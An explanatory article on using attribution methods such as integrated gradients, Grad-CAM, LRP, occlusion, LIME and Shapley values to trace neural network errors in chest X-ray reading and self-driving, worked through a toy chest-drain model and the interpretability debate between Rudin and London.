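# Using explanations of neural network decisions to find the inputs behind errors in medicine and driving

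## Why safety-critical uses need the cause of a decision

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Some networks read medical scans, and others steer cars. Attribution methods are techniques for working out which parts of an input (a patch of a scan, the image from one of a car's cameras, a blood test result) pushed a network towards a particular output. Doctors, engineers and accident investigators can use them to trace an error back to the input behind it, although researchers disagree about how far to trust the results.

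Suppose a network that classifies chest X-rays gives a score of 0.94 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) when the lung is healthy. A doctor who acts on the score may insert a chest drain the patient doesn't need. Or suppose an end-to-end driving model (one network that maps camera and other sensor data directly to a planned path) plans a path through a stationary trailer. The car may hit the trailer.

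The outputs are only a number and a curve on the road. The doctor cannot tell from 0.94 alone whether the network responded to the edge of the lung or to a plastic tube left across the chest by an earlier treatment. The engineer cannot tell from the curve alone whether glare washed out the front camera, or whether the trailer was in plain view and the network followed the lane markings that ran underneath it. Without knowing which happened, the engineer can only guess at a fix, because glare calls for a different camera or a second sensor, while a trailer in plain view calls for different training data.

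### What a network computes, and why nobody can read it

A network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the raw inputs in the first layer, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the previous layer's results in every later layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for a collapsed lung. The hospital picks a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". The score's distance from that threshold is one measure of the model's confidence.

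Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights, runs labelled examples through the network, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how the models learn, not what they learn.

Each calculation in a neural network is simple, but there are too many for a person to follow. A grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so a first layer of 1,000 units, each connected to every pixel, would have about 50 million weights. Practical image networks need fewer because they reuse weights across the image, but they still have millions. No single weight stands for "collapsed lung", and each weight's effect on the output depends on the other weights and on the image. Even if a company published every weight, a doctor would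 not learn from them why the network's output was 0.94. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call these internal parameters virtually incomprehensible for humans.

An attribution explains one output of a model through its inputs rather than its weights. It scores how much each input contributed to that output, usually by comparison with a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. Colouring the original image by these scores produces a saliency map, or heatmap. Some methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to each input.

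Here, "cause" means only what made the network produce 0.94, which is what an attribution describes. The attribution does not show what is wrong with the patient, so a doctor has to compare it with the patient's actual condition.

### How a good test score can hide a bad reason

Measuring how often a network is right can fail to show that it relies on the wrong cue, because developers usually draw the test cases from the same pool of data as the training cases. Any cue that predicts the label in the training cases will also predict it in the test cases. A cue is spurious, or a shortcut, when it goes along with the label in the data without being evidence for the condition or hazard itself. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that labels a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*,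 cites a chest X-ray network that picked up the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine.

Two models can get similar scores while relying on different inputs. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, trained two networks of different design on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. One was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But an attribution method called DeepLIFT gave age and gender close to zero importance in one network and much more in the other, a difference that a regulator could not have seen from the accuracy figures alone.

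A shortcut does no damage as long as inputs resemble the training data, but in practice they tend to change. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of change: weather and camera set-ups in driving, imaging protocols and anatomy in medicine, and one-off events such as a carnival or a bicycle race on the road. It also reports that image classifiers often produce high-confidence outputs on inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the 0.94 may be least informative on the unfamiliar cases where the doctor most needs it.

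Mislabelling a dog in a photo album is a nuisance, but the same kind of error in a hospital or on a motorway can injure someone, so knowing its cause is more useful there. A doctor who learns that a model based its score on a tube visible in the X-ray can reject the score immediately. An engineer who learns the same thing can collect X-rays that show tubes and healthy lungs, or mask the tubes, and retrain the model. The cause is also relevant to who should answer for the harm. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explanation as one input to accountability, alongside logs that let an auditor reconstruct what the system did. McDermid and colleagues add that the cause ultimately leads back to people, who chose the training data that gave an input its weight and accepted the resulting model.

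### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known example is a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and revisits. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a single weight.

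Besides the networks, the team tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their death rate.

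Reading the rule revealed this problem. The test score could not have revealed it, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

The team could have repaired the networks, for example by dropping the asthma field or retraining without asthmatic patients. But it shelved them because nobody could tell what other similar patterns they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and a network would have scored them as safe to send home. The team instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

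The team saw the pattern in the readable models and reasonably inferred that the networks must have it too. Nobody caught a neural network making the mistake, though people often retell the story that way. No patient was harmed, because the networks were never used on the ward.

What Caruana and colleagues added in 2015 was a model both accurate and readable. They used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, with 46 facts about each. Their model adds up separate contributions:

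$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact, such as age, that a doctor can look at. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of facts, and the model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Contributions are measured in log-odds, so a contribution of +1 would raise a risk of about 10% to about 23%. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

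The asthma pattern turned up again, and the fix was to set its term to zero or redraw it. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also suspicious. Both conditions appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma, and the original project had not noticed either pattern.

### Four occasions for a check

People may have months to find out which input caused a decision, or no usable time. McDermid and colleagues sort explanations by whether people need them before, at the same time as, or after a prediction. In practice, it helps to split the middle category, because a doctor reviewing one scan and a company monitoring a whole fleet have different tasks.

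| Occasion | Who does it | Time available | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before use | Developer, hospital or regulator | Usually weeks or months | Does the model rely on shortcuts across many cases? |
| Review of one decision | Doctor, or a driver supervising the car | Minutes for a doctor; seconds at most for a driver | Should I act on this output? |
| Monitoring in service | The company or hospital running the system, mostly by automatic alarm | On a road, less than the time it takes to carry out the plan | Is this output, or the recent run of them, suspect? |
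| Investigation after harm | Accident investigators, courts, the manufacturer | Usually months | What led to this outcome, and could it happen again? |

An auditor has time but does not know which decisions are wrong. Each attribution explains only one output, so the auditor has to compute many and look for a pattern, such as heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the same corner of the X-ray. An investigator starts from a known failure and can spend weeks analyzing a single moment, if somebody kept the sensor data.

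Reviewing a single decision is the hardest of the four to support. The DeepLIFT results for the ventilator networks took one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is acceptable when the question is what to do in the next hour. That delay makes them useless to a driver, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would benefit from explanations in the moment even if these came instantly. Beaudouin and colleagues make a similar point with a car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The supervising driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. That would not be enough for the crash investigator, who needs a detailed record of how the vehicle arrived at its action, and such a record would not help the driver brake.

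### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

All of this assumes that the attribution accurately describes how the network made its decision, and it may not. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes two properties that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

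Suppose that the network in the healthy-lung example responded to the tube. A heatmap that colours the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look for a collapse, is plausible but unfaithful. It reassures the doctor, who prepares to insert a drain. If the heatmap instead colours the tube, it is faithful but looks foolish, and the doctor rejects the network's result. The second map is more useful for finding errors, so a hospital that chooses an attribution method by asking its radiologists which maps look most sensible is liable to choose the wrong method.

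*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

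Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people to judge an explanation, or compare a heatmap with regions that experts have marked. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that user studies of this kind cannot assess faithfulness. Nobody can read the model's true reasons directly to compare them with the explanation, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The most intuitive proxy is an intervention, such as covering the tube and checking whether the score falls.

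The distinction also applies to the ventilator study. McDermid and colleagues observed that one network's importance scores were more consistent with clinical knowledge, because they gave more weight to things clinicians consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. This evidence of plausibility is a good reason to examine the other network more closely, but it does little to justify trusting the first.

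### Rudin's objection: use models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models that are interpretable by design in high-stakes settings, instead of trying to explain opaque models after the fact.

Rudin argues that every explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, its user can't tell which 10% to discard. An explanation can even reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and Rudin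 thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those two factors.

This argument applies most strongly to explanations that consist of a second, simpler model fitted to the first. It does not strictly apply to the many attribution methods that calculate their scores from the network itself. Her criticism of heatmaps still does, because they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Her two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

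Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data come as meaningful columns of facts. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. The 2015 pneumonia model also supports her case. It computes each prediction by adding up contributions read from curves, so those contributions are an exact attribution.

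McDermid and colleagues reply that interpretable models are less powerful than many alternatives and might not do the job well enough. In a self-driving car, they argue, it might be justifiable to use a stronger model whose errors investigators can still analyse afterwards. They give little evidence for this, but Rudin also has less evidence for models that take images as input. Her example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. She describes its accuracy as approximately equal to that of the ordinary network it came from, but classifying birds is a very different task from planning a path through traffic.

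Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how well an interpretable one does on the same task. This would settle many cases, though not the wider argument. For a table of patient measurements, that comparison should come before any heatmap. But it doesn't help a crash investigator, who has to explain the model that was in the car. Rudin also acknowledges that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed a model's reliance on the word "portable".

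### London's objection: medicine already trusts what it cannot explain

The philosopher Alex John London disagrees. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain even now why lithium steadies mood. He argues that what matters to a patient is whether a treatment works. If interpretable models are less accurate, choosing them leads to avoidable deaths. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is proof that they bring some benefit in return.

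Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer this argument in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for banning opaque systems outright, but deny that accuracy is the same as benefit to patients. A diagnosis helps only through what doctors and patients do with it, and doctors may ignore or misuse a system they cannot understand. The paper cites interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious regions, and did not much mind if it was inaccurate, because they would examine the regions themselves.

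As a forecast of who would die under the care hospitals were then giving, the asthma model was right. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. The fault was arguably in using a forecast for a purpose it did not fit, and a careful person might have spotted this for asthma without opening the model. But the original team missed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain, which came to light only when somebody read the model term by term. The other way to find such errors is a clinical trial. One was planned, and it would have revealed the mistake through harm to asthmatics who were sent home.

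The analogy with aspirin is also weak because a tablet stays the same from the trial to the next hospital, while a network's inputs change whenever the hospital buys a new scanner. A network's success last year at another site is therefore weaker evidence that it will work here. Testing it again at each site would catch many of the problems these changes cause, and London's emphasis on results is a good argument for doing so.

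Hatherley and colleagues, however, are skeptical of attribution. They think that explanations added afterwards introduce new uncertainty, and that highlighting the features behind a "high risk" breast scan gives a physician who disagrees little reason to change her mind. That seems right, but a physician looking for errors needs a reason to reject the output, and a heatmap that highlights a plastic tube gives her one if it is faithful.

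## Computing which inputs drove a wrong decision

An attribution depends on the network and the input, but also on choices that the analyst makes before running anything. The analyst has to pick an output to explain and something to compare it with, divide the input into parts, and decide what it means for a part to be absent. A toy model makes the effects of these choices easy to follow. It takes two inputs from a chest X-ray. $L$ is 1 if the image shows the displaced lung edge that marks a collapse, and 0 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if a chest drain is visible, and 0 otherwise. The model computes

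$$S = L + 2D + 2LD - 1$$

and reports a collapsed lung if $S$ is above 0. The term $2LD$ adds 2 when both signs are present. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the two often appear together in training data, and this model gives the drain twice the weight of the lung edge.

| Patient | $L$ | $D$ | $S$ | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, never treated | 0 | 0 | −1 | No collapse (correct) |
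| Treated, lung now healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | Collapse (false alarm) |
| Collapse, not yet treated | 1 | 0 | 0 | No collapse (missed) |
| Collapse, drain in place | 1 | 1 | 4 | Collapse (correct) |

The model detects a collapse only if somebody has already treated it.

### Choosing the output and the comparison

Before explaining an error, the analyst should check that they can reproduce it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) re-ran a chest X-ray classifier on a different computer with another version of the same software, and 553 of its 305,676 decisions changed. An attribution computed on the new setup could therefore explain a decision that the original system never made.

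An attribution explains a single number, which for a classifier is usually the class score before the network converts it into a probability. In many networks, the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1, so evidence for one class lowers the probability of the others. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the dog's pixels receive an attribution for "cat" because removing the dog changes the cat's probability.

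For a yes-or-no report, the margin over the threshold is more useful. Chapagai and colleagues define it as

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $p$ is the network's probability and $t$ is the threshold. The network reports the finding when $m$ is positive. Subtracting a constant doesn't alter how much each input contributed, but it shows how much evidence would have to disappear before the report changed. In the toy model the threshold is 0, so $S$ is already the margin. The treated patient is 1 above the threshold and the drain contributes 2, so without the drain there would be no false alarm.

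A driving model's planned path is a list of future positions, which the analyst has to reduce to one number. For the car that plans a path through a trailer, this could be the smallest distance between the path and the trailer, or the planned speed two seconds ahead. The two numbers can have different explanations, since lane markings might determine where the car goes while a green light determines how fast it goes. Many attribution methods work with either number. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that their method works on any differentiable output.

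People who ask why a network chose one answer often have an alternative in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about a single class from questions about a group such as dogs. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. For an error, the natural alternative is the right answer, so the analyst can ask why the network reported pneumonia rather than heart failure, or why the car continued rather than stopped. The analyst can then explain the difference between the two answers' scores, $F_A - F_B$, in which evidence that supports both equally cancels out.

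### Choosing the parts and the baseline

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has over 150,000 inputs, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in their review, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*. Few people need a score for each one. It is better to group inputs into parts the investigator could act on, and score those. An engineer who suspects a faulty sensor needs a score for each camera, while a radiologist needs one for each region of the image. A hospital record often stores a blood test as a value plus a flag for whether anyone ran the test, and these two fields should share a score.

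Attributions to larger parts of the input can also be more reliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels that gave a high score only when both pixels had the value 127, so changing either one reversed the classification. Integrated gradients, a popular method described below, sometimes gave one of the two pixels an attribution of zero. Attributions summed over regions were more reliable in their image examples. Their method, XRAI, divides the image into overlapping segments of several sizes and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area.

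The baseline represents the absence of evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends one that the network scores near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But with a black baseline, a method that multiplies by the difference from the baseline gives no attribution to black pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a black beetle whose attribution falls on the bright background instead. This is a serious problem when explaining decisions about collapsed lungs, because the air that escapes into the chest looks black on an X-ray. XRAI uses both a black and a white baseline, so that every pixel differs from at least one of them.

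In a patient record, zero may be a poor baseline, since a heart rate of zero describes a dead patient. A similar patient with the correct prediction is usually better. The analyst can also average over many baselines, in which case the attributions add up to the model's score for the patient minus its mean score for the baselines (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024).

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the toy model, the drain accounts for the whole false alarm when the baseline is a healthy patient with no drain. When the baseline is another treated patient, the drain accounts for none of the false alarm, because both patients have drains. If half of the baselines have drains and half do not, the drain's contribution is 1 instead of 2. All three results are correct, so readers can't interpret a result unless the report states the baseline.

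### Missed findings, and errors that no input explains

In a false alarm, something in the input raised the score, and the analyst can look for it. Missed findings are harder to trace because the network may have failed to respond to something in the input, which leaves little to highlight.

The toy model gives the untreated collapse a score of 0 and misses it. Compared with the healthy patient, the lung edge raised the score by 1 and the absence of a drain changed nothing. This is accurate but does not explain the miss, because no part of the image lowered the score. The score was too low because there was no drain. An analyst would see this only by comparing the patient with one whose collapse the model detected. In that comparison, the missing drain lowers the score by 4. For a real network, the comparison could be an X-ray of a similar collapse that it reported correctly.

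A heatmap of a missed finding can also look reassuring. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, attributions for missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than those for findings the network correctly ruled out. They interpret the missed findings as near misses, in which the evidence was strong but did not reach the threshold.

Sometimes the threshold is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues set their thresholds using data from the training hospital. At Stanford, the convolutional network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, and the other network detected none at all. Both still tended to score patients with edema above those without it, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76. The threshold can explain these errors without any misleading object in the X-rays, so the remedy is a new threshold. In the toy model, lowering the threshold from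 0 to −0.5 would catch the untreated collapse without affecting the healthy patient, but it would not fix the false alarm, which the drain caused.

The label may also be wrong. Software extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, and Chapagai and colleagues think some of the apparent false alarms there were real findings missing from the labels. Checking the threshold and the label takes less effort than investigating a heatmap, so it makes sense to check them first.

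### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output $F$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In the toy model, the gradient is $1 + 2D$ for the lung edge and $2 + 2L$ for the drain. For the treated patient these are 3 and 2, so the gradient ranks the lung edge first, although the image contains no displaced edge. The gradient correctly describes what would happen if such an edge started to appear, but it doesn't identify what caused the false alarm. Multiplying each gradient by its input's value gives 0 for the lung edge and 2 for the drain, which is the right order.

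Multiplying the gradient by the input fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so its product with the input is also zero, even though the entire output is due to $x$. A gradient map can omit strong evidence for the same reason.

Gradients also fluctuate from pixel to pixel. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their gradients. These methods are fast because each gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but they require access to its weights.

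### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the flat region by averaging gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced steps. The attributions then add up, apart from a small approximation error, to the difference between the output and the baseline's output:

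$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

For the false alarm, the line runs from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The lung edge does not change along this line, so its attribution is 0. The drain goes from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 2, so its attribution is 2, which equals the rise in the score from −1 to 1.

When both signs are present, $L$ and $D$ rise together. The gradient for $L$ rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, while the gradient for $D$ rises from 2 to 4 and averages 3. The averages add up to 5, which equals the rise from −1 to 4. Each input receives half of the $2LD$ term.

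Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the sum is off, the analyst should add steps. This checks the arithmetic but can't detect a badly chosen baseline.

Two examples show how maps of each input's contribution to a network's output can reveal errors. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" pushed the output towards the yes-or-no type. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions received positive scores and their interiors negative ones. A map that showed only the size of each score, and not its sign, would have hidden that difference.

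Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by listing properties that a fair division of credit ought to have, such as the sum above. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from baseline to input also have most of these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line was guaranteed to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives different lists of properties that do identify the method uniquely. I don't think the method's uniqueness matters much to someone investigating an error. Integrated gradients has the listed properties in the two-pixel test too, yet it can still give zero to a pixel that decides the outcome,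 because the average includes points on the line where the network may behave very differently.

### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its later layers keep a rough spatial layout. The last such layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each recording where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A_k$ by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid, adds the maps and discards negative values:

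$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad G(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's grid often has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 7 by 7 grid has cells 32 pixels across, so a drain close to the lung edge may share a cell with it. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, which hides evidence against the finding and is unhelpful when the error is a miss. When comparing two diagnoses, it is therefore better to subtract their scores before applying Grad-CAM than to subtract the finished maps.

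Many convolutional networks end by averaging each feature map and passing the averages through one linear layer. Their score is

$$F = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v) + b$$

where $w_k$ are weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The gradient with respect to every cell of map $k$ is then $w_k/Z$. Apart from that constant factor, Grad-CAM becomes the positive part of an older method, the class activation map $C(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$. Adding up $C$ over the grid gives

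$$\sum_{u,v} C(u,v) = Z\,(F - b)$$

So the map takes the score, minus its bias, and spreads it over the image.

In the toy model, for example, suppose the grid has 100 cells and the drain crosses ten of them, with an activity of 10 in each. The average activity, $D$, is then 1. With a weight of 2, each of the ten cells gets 20 in the class activation map, for a total of 200. The score is 1 and the bias is −1, so the formula also gives $100 \times (1 + 1) = 200$.

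Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map is not an independent measurement of the decision. When a false alarm is confident, a bright map only shows again that the score was high. The position of the bright area does add information, since it shows whether the evidence lies on the lung or the drain. When both are present, an earlier layer must have detected the combination to produce the $2LD$ term, and the map places that term's share wherever the detector responded, which could be on the lung or the drain.

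### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the inputs that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. One common rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_k w_{kj} + b_j}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ and $b_j$ is the unit's bias. DeepLIFT, the method in the ventilator study, is a close relative that measures everything against a baseline.

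Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output. In the toy model, one network might compute $LD$ by multiplying its inputs, and another might use a unit that computes $\max(0, L + D - 1)$. Since $L$ and $D$ are always 0 or 1, the two networks give the same output for every patient. For a collapse with a drain, LRP gives 2 and 3 in the multiplying network if it splits the product equally. In the other network, the rule above gives 3 and 4, with the unit's bias absorbing the excess. Integrated gradients gives 2 and 3 in both. The objection matters most to someone comparing two networks, as a regulator might. It matters less to an investigator with one network, who may want to know how that particular network did the calculation.

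Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. A standard LRP package worked on none of them, and AttnLRP, a version designed for the attention layers of vision transformers, worked as intended on only one.

### Covering parts of the input

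Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a grey or black patch and records the fall in the score:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without part } i)$$

Covering parts of the image requires no access to the network's weights, so a hospital could use this method on a product it buys. For the false alarm, covering the drain lowers the toy score by 2 and covering the lung edge changes nothing. For the collapse with a drain, covering the lung edge lowers the score from 4 to 1, and covering the drain lowers it from 4 to 0. These falls of 3 and 4 total 7, although the score is only 5 above the baseline, because each fall includes the whole $2LD$ term.

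It is not enough for the inputs' scores to add up to the network's output. Occlusion shows that the network would still report a collapsed lung if the lung edge were hidden, but not if the drain were hidden. The patient does have a collapsed lung, so an accuracy test would count the report as correct, even though it depends on the drain used to treat the condition.

Occlusion works badly when the input contains duplicate evidence. If a network responds to any drain and the patient has two, covering either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero. The patch can also distort the result, because a black square on an X-ray may look unlike anything in the training data. Abhishek and Kamath add that the result applies only to the exact parts covered and the way they were covered.

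RISE covers many parts at once. It creates $N$ random masks, runs the network on each masked image, and averages the masks in proportion to the scores:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F(x \odot M_n)\,M_{n,i}$$

$M_{n,i}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves part $i$ visible and 0 if it hides it, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average fraction of the image left visible. Each attribution is therefore roughly the average score of the images in which that part was visible. With all four possible masks of the toy inputs, RISE gives 0 for the lung edge and 1 for the drain in the false alarm, and 2 for the lung edge and 2.5 for the drain in the collapse with a drain. RISE maps tend to be diffuse because an unimportant part gets the average score rather than zero.

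LIME also runs the network on randomly masked copies, but then fits a simple linear model to the results. It chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_n \pi_n\Big(F(x_n) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{n,i}\Big)^2$$

where $z_{n,i}$ is 1 if part $i$ is visible in copy $n$, and $\pi_n$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted $w_i$ is the attribution. The parts are usually patches of similar colour, and Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 masked copies for each explanation.

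A linear model has no term for $LD$, so the weighting determines how much of that contribution each sign receives. If all four masked versions of the collapse with a drain count equally, LIME gives 2 and 3. As the version with both signs hidden counts for less, the result moves towards 3 and 4. Random sampling adds variation. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, LIME's maps were among the least stable when the image changed slightly.

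### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a method for dividing a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching the inputs to their real values one at a time. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the score over all possible orders:

$$a_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)\big]$$

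Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $F(T)$ is the score when the inputs in $T$ have their real values and the rest are at the baseline.

For the collapse with a drain, adding the lung edge first raises the score by 1, from −1 to 0, and adding it after the drain raises the score by 3, from 1 to 4, for an average of 2. The drain adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 3. The two averages always add up to the total rise in the score, which here is 5, from −1 to 4.

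Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

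Shapley values get harder to calculate exactly as inputs are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations of present and absent inputs. Six cameras have only 64 combinations, so an investigator can calculate their Shapley values exactly, but the 46 facts in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion. For an image, adding the pixels one at a time in even a single random order takes as many runs of the network as there are pixels. Chapagai and colleagues used a gradient-based method from SHAP, a widely used family of approximations, with 50 other X-rays as baselines and 100 samples per explanation. Exact Shapley values also share a weakness with occlusion, because many of the combinations look unlike any real image.

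The table gives each method's attributions for the toy model, together with the average times that Nishankar and colleagues measured on one graphics processor.

| Method | Healthy lung with drain ($L$, $D$) | Collapse with drain ($L$, $D$) | Access needed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 3, 4 | Weights | 32 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | Weights | 480 ms |
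| Grad-CAM | All on the drain | Depends on where the network detects the combination | Weights and feature maps | 27 ms |
| LRP | 0, 2 | 2, 3 or 3, 4 | Weights and a rule for each layer | 57 ms (AttnLRP, one network) |
| Occlusion | 0, 2 | 3, 4 | Outputs only | 11 s |
| RISE | 0, 1 | 2, 2.5 | Outputs only | 670 ms |
| LIME | 0, 2 | 2 to 3, 3 to 4 | Outputs only | 1.5 s |
| Shapley values | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | Outputs only if exact; weights for gradient approximations | 33 ms (gradient approximation) |

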